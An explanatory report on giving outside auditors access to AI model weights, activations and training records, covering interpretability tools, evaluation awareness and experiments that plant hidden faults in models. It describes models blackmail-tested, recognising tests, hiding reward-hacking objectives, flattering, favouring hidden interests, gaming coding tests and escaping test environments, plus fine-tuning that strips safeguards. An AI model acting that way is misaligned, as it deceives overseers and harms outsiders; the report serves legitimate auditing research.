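# Who should have access to AI model internals for auditing and finding risks

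## What model internals are and who asks to examine them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the use of these models, but their customers see only what a model writes. Model internals are the numbers behind that text: the model's learned numbers (its weights), the intermediate values it computes while processing an input (its activations), the raw scores it gives to each possible next piece of text (its logits), and the gradients, which measure how a small change in one of these numbers would change the result. A developer's own staff can examine all of these, but outsiders who test the model mostly cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of the leading AI companies, reported that outside evaluators rarely if ever received model internals or training data.

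In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. In response, a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The debate is now about which evaluators should get access and how much they may examine.

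### How a model produces the next word

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token, which in a large model is thousands of numbers long. The lists pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model multiplies the numbers by its weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and adds the result to each list. The activations at a layer are the numbers in these lists at that point. The word "bank" starts with the same numbers in "river bank" and "savings bank", but after a few layers the numbers differ because the word before it has changed them. The model uses the same weights to compute new activations for each input.

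After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is" and the only candidates are "boiling" with a logit of 2, "on" with 1 and "purple" with 0. The three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program draws one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If it draws "boiling", the user sees only that word, but someone with the logits can also calculate that "purple" had a 9 percent chance.

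Many models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often hide this text from users, but the model generates it the same way as its other output, and it may not match what the activations contain.

A model's weights come from training. The developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and computes the gradient, which shows how much the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The developer then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the error, and repeats the process over an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning uses the same process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Testers can use gradients with respect to the input to look for the input changes most likely to make the model fail. They can also use fine-tuning, which can bring back abilities that safety training suppressed. *Black-Box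 Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

### Tools for reading activations

A person cannot interpret a list of several thousand numbers just by reading it. Interpretability tools are methods or programs that read or change activations to learn what a model represents.

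A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the activations for the evaluator prompt from those for the user prompt, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one to get a direction, v. A new prompt with activations a gets the score a·v, where a high score indicates ordinary use and a low score indicates a test. At its best layer, the probe separated real conversations from test questions better than chance in all six models they tried, though at several other layers it did worse than chance. Success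 shows only that the activations contain the distinction, and the model may not use it.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first deciding what to look for. They train it to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, then label the entries by looking at the texts that trigger them most strongly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a model that Anthropic had trained to have odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and found a dictionary entry for that habit. However, the dictionary can be incomplete, and the labels are interpretations.

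Steering changes the activations while the model runs. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "test" end of their direction, models became more likely to write that they were in a test. This is evidence that the direction affects what the models write, which a probe alone cannot give. But steering is imprecise, and at some strengths one of the models returned empty answers.

The newest tools describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). A natural language autoencoder, which needs no question, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt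 activation closely matches the original. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested scored 0.6 to 0.8 on the usual scale, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

That score compares lists of numbers and does not check whether anything in the description is true, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false statements about the input, and they advise reading for themes that recur over several tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims, but they also found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. For oracles, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes information present in an activation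 from information the oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention something is poor evidence that it is absent.

### Four depths of access

Casper and colleagues took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for access to information about a model rather than to the model itself.

| Access | What the outsider may do | What this makes possible |
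|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Test questions, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Also see logits or some activations, or do limited fine-tuning | Exact probabilities in place of repeated sampling, simple probes |
| White-box | Inspect and change activations, gradients and logits in full, and fine-tune, with or without holding a copy of the weights | Gradient-guided attacks, every tool described above, searches for suppressed abilities |
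| Outside-the-box | Study training data, code, documents and internal test results | Tracing a fault to its source, checking how the developer ran its own tests |

Writers on the subject define the levels of access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts the chain of thought as grey-box and custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put the chain of thought under black-box and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data under grey-box. Readers therefore learn little from a company's announcement of "grey-box access" unless the company lists the operations it permits. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which the auditor can run any white-box procedure but cannot copy the weights. This is one form of structured access, in which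 outsiders work through a controlled interface and the weights stay with the developer.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the actual system behaves and can be used in the same way whatever the system's design.

### One question at four depths

An auditor may want to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only in tests will mislead people who rely on the results. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic describe a simulated scenario that tests whether the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer called Kyle. The model reads that Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair.

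An auditor with black-box access can read the model's replies and ask it questions. In the published transcript, the model declines to blackmail Kyle, and its reasoning never mentions a test. The auditor can ask whether the conversation came from an evaluation, but the question may lead the model to an inference it hadn't made at the time, and the auditor has to trust the answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that rewriting a prompt could make a model much worse at saying whether it was in a test, while a probe on the activations still distinguished tests from ordinary use almost perfectly.

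Grey-box access lets the auditor learn more from the follow-up question. If the model answers "no", the auditor can compare the logits for "yes" and "no" to see how close the model was to answering "yes", without asking hundreds of times. Given activations from a layer or two, the auditor can also run a probe, though its result may well disagree with the text. Over 1,000 test prompts, Heidari and colleagues found that a prompt's probe score was almost no help in predicting whether the model would write about a test in response. The models may have represented the test without mentioning it, or the probe may have picked up something else, such as the format of benchmark questions. The auditor can't tell which with grey-box access.

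With white-box access, an auditor can look for signs of test recognition in the model's activations. Anthropic's researchers ran a natural language autoencoder over the blackmail transcript, and one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". An auditor could then steer the activations away from test recognition and see whether the model still leaves Kyle alone. Nobody can directly observe what the model takes the situation to be, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions indirectly. Steering towards or away from recognition moved the descriptions in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts produced equal or fewer signs of it, though several of those differences were within noise. The tool also misses cases. On the blackmail test as a whole, its descriptions showed recognition less often than the model's own written reasoning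 did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from replies thousands of tokens long.

Outside-the-box access helps an auditor find out where the model's recognition of the blackmail test came from. The auditor could search the training data for published accounts of the test, or ask for the developer's results on earlier versions of the model. Heidari and colleagues did something similar with the Olmo models, using saved copies from each stage of training. They found that the distinction between tests and ordinary use was already present before fine-tuning and became clearer after the first round of it.

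### Auditing and risk discovery

Auditing, in the narrow sense, means checking a developer's claims, while risk discovery means looking for problems that nobody has identified. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "audit" for both verifying claims and the broader work of evaluating systems against standards, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which one took place.

*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), by Apollo Research, gives examples of claims that an auditor could check. Apollo is a private evaluator that studies scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. It wants every leading developer to be able to state that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would detect subversive reasoning. An auditor would need logs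 to check the claim about internal use, and may well need activations to check the claim about detection, since reasoning that a model never writes down will not appear in any transcript.

A search for unknown problems doesn't start with a claim that determines what access is needed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or Arabic, and Anthropic's researchers could not explain why. They read the autoencoder's descriptions and saw that the model represented the user as a native speaker of the other language well before it replied. This suggested faulty training examples, and the researchers later found prompts that someone had translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what they could have asked a question-answering tool to discover this. The investigation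 needed both white-box and outside-the-box access, and nobody could have specified that beforehand. A developer that grants access claim by claim can support a good audit, but it will prevent most work of this kind.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of large AI developers, sorts outside work by its purpose. In *confirmation*, outsiders check the developer's own tests by rerunning them, reviewing their design, or following the reasoning from results to conclusions. In *robustness* work, they use methods they choose themselves, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. In *supplementation*, they provide expertise or labour the developer lacks. Confirmation is close to auditing, and robustness work leaves the most room for finding risks. Supplementation mainly helps the developer, so hiring a biologist to design a test, for example, does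 not in itself subject the company to an outside check.

The Forum would give assessors only the minimum information necessary, and suggests that a representative version of the model plus existing documents may be enough for open-ended work. Any leak would harm its members, so their caution is understandable. But assessors could not have explained the Russian answers with only those materials.

### Who might look inside

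Developer staff already have full access to their systems and know them better than anyone. But they work for a company that profits from releasing those systems, and *Frontier AI Auditing* identifies groupthink as another danger.

Government institutes, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found faults that developers then fixed. They are also the natural choice for tests that involve classified knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* still favors private auditors, arguing that they can pay higher salaries and expand faster, and that they are harder to use for political ends.

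Contracted evaluators bring specialised methods and experience across several companies. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models carry out AI research on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming. Both need the goodwill of the companies they test. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo asks for the same access as an employee, partly because of evaluation awareness. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in whether companies grant this access.

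Small interpretability firms have tools for reading activations. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including one such firm, Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but complained that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised.

Academics invent and criticise many of the methods that everyone else uses. Casper and colleagues note that academics have historically worked mostly on models with open weights and data. Heidari and colleagues, at the Mila institute in Montreal, also worked on such models. Results from this academic work may not carry over to the most capable closed models.

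Domain experts can recognize the dangers in their own field. A biosecurity specialist, for example, can judge whether a test question about laboratory work covers the step that keeps people from making a weapon. Few of these experts can also interpret activations, and the Forum says that people with both this kind of expertise and deep technical knowledge of AI are rare.

The public bears much of the risk and has no obligations to developers. It can already examine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Alongside *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic released its training code and an interactive web page where anyone can read descriptions of the activations of several open models, but not Claude's.

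## The arguments for deeper access and for wider participation

Proposals to open AI models to outsiders usually combine two arguments. The first is that evaluators need to see inside a model because they can't learn enough from its outputs. The second is that more people, and more kinds of people, should examine these models. Neither argument implies the other. A government could give a copy of the weights to a single inspector, and anyone can test a public chatbot for faults without seeing inside it.

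### Why outputs may not be enough

Casper and colleagues made the first full case for deeper access in 2024. They argued that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, that good test results can be misleading, and that a model's internals and development records contain evidence that its outputs don't.

Auditors can test only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^100 different 20-token prompts. Almost all of them are gibberish, but even tests limited to realistic prompts can miss rare failures. If an auditor draws 10,000 prompts at random from real traffic and the model handles every one properly, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail about 30,000 times a day. Attackers add to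 the risk because they search for the rare prompts that cause failures. Casper and colleagues conclude that output tests can show that a fault exists but, without further assumptions, can't show that there are none.

Access to a model's internals helps testers direct their search for bad behaviour. They can use gradients to guide changes to the input, or alter the activations directly to see whether any nearby internal state produces the behaviour. If a model stays safe under such changes, that gives more reason for confidence than if it only stays safe on a list of prompts, although the evidence Casper and colleagues cite for this comes from image models.

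They also report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open-weight model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed one. This shows how useful gradients are, but also that outsiders could find serious faults in closed models without access to those models' internals.

Access to internals could sometimes show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. The logic is sound, but the condition is hard to establish, because another classifier might succeed where an auditor's probe failed. The condition will also rarely hold, since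 a capable model must represent most of what a user says openly to follow the conversation.

The case for development records is stronger. An auditor who sees only outputs can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, which matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that earlier users had overlooked. Internal test reports show how a developer responded to bad results, which prompting the model can't reliably reveal. None of this evidence comes from weights or activations, so a company could grant full white-box access and still withhold it.

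### What has changed since 2024

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, extended the case for white-box audits to partial access by sorting evaluation techniques according to how much of the model each one requires. ("GPAI" is the European Union's term for general-purpose AI.) An evaluator who receives the activations of a single layer can train a sparse autoencoder or try steering, but needs more access to trace how a behaviour arises through the model. A developer's refusal to give full access therefore doesn't justify refusing partial access.

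They are less convincing when they say that internals reveal harmful capabilities "independent of deployment". They concede soon afterwards that one model can behave very differently in different applications, which makes its risk hard to judge in absolute terms. An evaluator who finds a capability in the activations still doesn't know what a finished product, with its own filters and tools, will do.

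The larger addition is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In 2024, Casper and colleagues worried mainly about developers who know the tests and adjust a model to pass them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, focuses on the model itself and urges evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the result of a black-box test.

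That assumption is stronger than the evidence supports. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the o3 model's written reasoning to remove its thoughts about being tested, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. Awareness can therefore matter a lot, but one model in one set of tests doesn't show that it always does. Editing written reasoning also requires less than white-box access. The case for access to activations depends on models recognising a test without writing that down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, where tools for reading activations found unwritten awareness in 6.5 percent of cases, while the model put its awareness into words in 0.8 percent.

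Apollo Research proposes a parity rule under which outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a developer's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows what its staff used, while an outsider may not know what to ask for. One weakness is that a developer that never looks at activations would not have to give outsiders access to them.

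By September 2026 Apollo Research was also arguing that testing a finished model, at any depth, comes too late to prevent some harms. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on whether the company monitors every use of the model and what it does after a warning, which testing the model reveals little about.

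### How little access would do

Opponents of deep access can reply that evaluators should receive only as much access as they need to answer their question. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, says the right degree of access depends on the question. A researcher may need only a system's inputs and outputs to find out whether it produces unlawfully discriminatory results. Google went further while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claiming there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs against outputs.

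Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated. The claim is somewhat persuasive for discrimination, because the people a system rejects care about its decision, regardless of its activations. It is much less persuasive for rare or concealed faults. One commenter quoted by NTIA gave another reason for deeper access, arguing that an auditor assessing what a thief could do with stolen weights must be able to do the same things with them.

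*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) provides the theory behind limited access. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms. *Use controls* determine who may use the model and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version.

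Shevlane argues against publishing only the harmless parts of a system, saying that technical know-how has no "sweet spot" at which people know enough to do good with it but too little to do harm. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produced its text, because the text was sometimes offensive. The chatbot couldn't reply without that code, but users who found replacement code online had the complete system. A developer that discovers a danger after release can also cancel a login, but it can't take back a published file.

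Structured access can still be deep. Shevlane suggests that researchers could upload an analysis program for the developer to run on the model, or that trustworthy researchers could get deeper access than ordinary customers. Casper and colleagues start from the case for deeper access and propose a similar arrangement, "de facto white-box" access. They accept that leaks are a danger but argue that on-site work, contracts and legal duties could reduce the risk from auditors to roughly the level that employees already pose.

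People still disagree about who should decide how much access is enough. A minimum-access rule suits checking specific claims, but not open-ended searches like the one into Claude's Russian answers. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to particular requests and having someone rule on the objections. This is the better default for open-ended work because neither side can tell in advance which request will matter.

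### Why more people should look

The argument for wider participation is that developers have a stake in the result, experts from different fields notice different failures, and people trust findings that others can repeat.

Few people deny that developers have a stake in how their models are evaluated. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* observes that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies selling AI help design the evaluations and also use them for marketing. Yet NTIA also notes that pressure on firms to open up to outside scrutiny may make their self-examination less rigorous. An engineer who expects strangers to read a memo may well write a less candid one. This is a good reason to let companies keep some internal criticism private, but not a reason to rely on that criticism alone.

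Even an honest company can miss problems with its own models, so self-interest isn't the only concern. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial in *Science*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz gave the companies credit for reporting this but noted that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic found its models' break-ins only when it reviewed its records months later.

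Adding evaluators achieves little unless their methods and blind spots differ. If each of five evaluators has a 30 percent chance of noticing a fault, and their chances are independent, at least one will notice it 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7^5). If all five use the same method and share the same blind spots, the figure stays near 30 percent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, reflects this by asking companies to take in several organisations with different expertise and to let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.

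Not everyone who tests a model needs to see its activations. A biologist can work from the model's answers and ask an interpretability researcher to follow up on anything odd. Much of the benefit of wider participation may require legal protection rather than access to internals. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who test its models, and that company policies often discouraged such work. It recommends a safe harbor, a guarantee that good-faith researchers will not face penalties. This would let far more people test models without requiring developers to reveal secrets about internals.

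### Winning trust and deserving it

Letting others check a result can build trust in it, as in mathematics. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems and produced proofs that a computer can check. Anybody can download those proofs and verify them in minutes, without taking OpenAI's word for the results. Outsiders can rarely check safety findings this easily, because repeating one requires the same version of the model, the same test and the same depth of access. Hardly anyone else will have these if the evaluator works inside a company and the model is unreleased. Structured access could help by letting another team rerun the analysis on the same stored version.

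People may believe a finding that doesn't deserve their trust. A finding deserves trust when it would probably have been different had the model been unsafe. Passes from a lenient assessor and a strict one may look identical in a press release, but they should affect a reader's confidence differently. Suppose the reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the lenient assessor passes 95 percent of safe models and 80 percent of unsafe ones, a pass should raise the reader's estimate that the model is safe to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54 percent. If the strict assessor passes 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones, a pass should raise it to 82 percent.

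Wider participation can make audit findings both more trusted and more deserving of trust, but not automatically. When a company's critics choose and run their own tests and find no problems, their result deserves more trust than the same result from the company's friends. But a company that consults a hundred people may win trust without giving anyone more reason to trust the findings. Polls can measure whether the public believes a finding, but not whether the evidence justifies that belief.

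Shevlane similarly distinguishes between "democratising" AI by letting many people use it and by letting people collectively influence how developers design and deploy it. Evaluators who may inspect a model but have no say in what happens afterwards have only something like the first.

### Restricting access to vetted evaluators

Every additional person with deep access is another possible source of a leak, and nobody can take back leaked information. NTIA therefore recommends vetting researchers, monitoring them and limiting what they can access. It also raises a concern about third parties' privacy, since a test for discrimination in lending might expose loan applicants' records.

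Some would leave the most sensitive tests to governments. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers, and Tech Policy Press calls this a good first step. Secrecy makes sense for such a test, because a published version could guide attackers and let developers train their models to pass. A government also doesn't depend on a developer for its next contract. But when results are classified, the public has to trust the government instead of the company, and a small group of officials with similar backgrounds will share blind spots.

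Vetting by the industry has a different weakness. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The leading AI companies would fund it and volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Vetting would keep most of its security benefit if the vetters checked only people's backgrounds and security practices, and had no control over what those people test or publish.

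### Releasing the weights

Some people would remove gatekeepers by publishing the weights, which Shevlane grants in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* helps researchers study a model. Researchers would not need an invitation from the developer or fear losing it, which would give them more independence than any contract could guarantee. Any laboratory with enough computing power could also repeat another's experiment with full access to the model's internals.

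However, once a model is released for download, users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer usually can't know how they are using it. Release also spreads power less evenly than its supporters hope. Shevlane argues that it gives each user the freedom to use the model but no power over how others use it. He compares AI to handcuffs. Making handcuffs widely available does not give everyone the power to arrest people, because the police are the ones with legal permission to use them.

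Releasing a model's weights also leaves out much of what an auditor wants, such as incident logs, records of internal tests and an account of how the company uses the model internally. The case against releasing dangerous models is therefore strong, and even the oversight argument for release is weaker than it looks. Open-weight models remain valuable as practice material, since attacks developed on them also worked on GPT-4.

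### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) was published after the leading companies had promised to let evaluators in, and discusses how to make the results useful. Its title is an objection to both arguments, because an evaluator with full access may still use a poor tool, look in the wrong place or run out of time. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about benchmarks. Companies test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make much broader claims. Saying that evaluators had white-box access doesn't support any claim about safety unless they also say what they looked for and how likely they were to find it.

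Casper and colleagues call deep access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit. They also warn that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it creates unwarranted trust and discourages further scrutiny. This warning is mainly about shallow audits, but a badly done deep audit could mislead more people because it sounds more thorough.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, applied this worry to policy in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). It warned that a badly built assessment system could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An employer can comply with such a law and point to the audit when someone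 complains, even if applicants are no better off.

The case for access still holds, because an evaluator without it can't do better. But a rule granting access should also specify what the assessment has to establish. Casper and colleagues and the AI Evaluator Forum both want evaluators to disclose their methods and the access they had, which would at least let readers tell a deep search from a superficial one.

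### Evaluators who need the developer's goodwill

The argument for wider participation assumes that outsiders are independent, but an evaluator chosen by the developer may not be. Journalists and lawyers raised this concern soon after the companies made their promises. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported questions about the field's independence and its science, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

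Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives the most detailed criticism. He examined AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, and found that its employment question covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. METR could therefore answer "No" for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from doing the assessment. Bak-Coleman does not show that any of these ties changed a finding, but conflict-of-interest rules exist because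 outsiders usually can't show that.

Evaluators' financial dependence on developers is easier to fix than their dependence on them for future access. The Forum's letter rules out payment that depends on findings, and AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But an evaluator that takes no money still wants to be given access again. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the safety group Redwood Research replied that its work depends little on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". An organisation with plenty of other work can say this, but it would be much harder for one whose main business is deep examination of closed models.

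As long as the developer controls access, deeper access therefore puts pressure on an evaluator's independence, because the more its work requires a company's internals, the more it loses if the company shuts it out. Conflict-of-interest forms can't remove that pressure, but changing who grants access could. Shevlane suggested in 2022 that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access for interpretability tests. An evaluator with a legal right to return could publish an unwelcome finding without losing access to the next model.

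## Experiments on what auditors find with and without internals

Researchers measure how much access helps auditors by planting a fault in a model, asking auditors to find it, and counting how often they succeed. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can compare auditors who see only outputs with auditors who can also read activations, retrain the model or search its training data. Deeper access helped in some of these experiments, but in others a well-chosen prompt did as well or better.

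### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to reward hack, meaning to score well in training by exploiting mistakes in how the developer grades answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access then looked for the fault without knowing what it was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

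This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much internals contributed. Four teams are too few for a firm comparison, and an auditor who can search the training data may find the cause there without learning anything from the activations. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

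Later work on the same model separates the two contributions better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave natural language autoencoders to AI agents that ran the audit on their own, and these agents were better at finding the root cause of the fault than agents without them. They could find it without seeing the training data that had caused the fault, which agents in earlier work had not managed. The researchers had also kept that data out of the autoencoders' training. Internals can therefore be enough on their own, at least for this model and with a tool that Anthropic built.

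Training data alone can also be enough to find a fault. Lamerton and Roger tested models that secretly favoured one person's interests. A fixed set of output-only tests detected nothing when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, but an AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out planted examples. This check requires only outside-the-box access. The experiment didn't include any interpretability tools, so it doesn't show whether activations would have revealed the same fault.

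### When better prompts find more

AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 faulty models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either sample conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

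The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the faulty model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools all worked through prompts. The agent's success rate rose to 58.0 percent when the model continued raw text outside the usual chat format, 53.2 percent when it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 51.6 percent when its reply had to begin with words the auditor chose. For all three tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it succeeded in 34.5 to 35.0 percent of runs with the same techniques, no better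 than with chat alone. The gain therefore came from the variety of prompts rather than from deeper access to the model.

Interpretability tools gave smaller and less consistent gains. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2 percent with chat to 46.9 percent with a white-box tool. On models with the stronger training, its success rate was almost 4 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3 percent overall, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued those.

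Internals helped a lot in some cases that the averages hide. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this test, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With forced openings, it succeeded in 15. Another group gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find that, but when the models had to write the user's message, they invented users from Anthropic, from which the agent worked out the behaviour.

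These results measure an auditor and a tool together. For models that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder showed entries about competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are now available, and they may learn more from the same activations and also from chat.

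Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar ranking with simpler faults. They trained some models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, others to follow a coded instruction without revealing it, and others to know the user's gender while denying it. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, writing the start of the model's reply for it or having it write the user's message revealed the coded instruction and the gender more than 90 percent of the time. Almost no method worked well on the secret word.

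White-box tools also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without first recalling the secret, in which case the activations don't contain it. The tools worked better on ordinary questions, where the model had to use what it knew. To check that the signal was real, the researchers ran the same tools on the original models. There, the tools didn't help the auditor, except slightly on the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

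Cywiński and colleagues count a method as black-box if it only feeds in tokens and samples the next ones. This includes writing part of the model's reply or having the model continue the user's turn. Ordinary chat products don't allow either, so these results don't show that the public can audit a model as well as an insider can. A developer could offer these functions to evaluators without exposing weights or activations, and judging by both experiments, they would be among the most useful things it could offer.

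### When the model's own account is false

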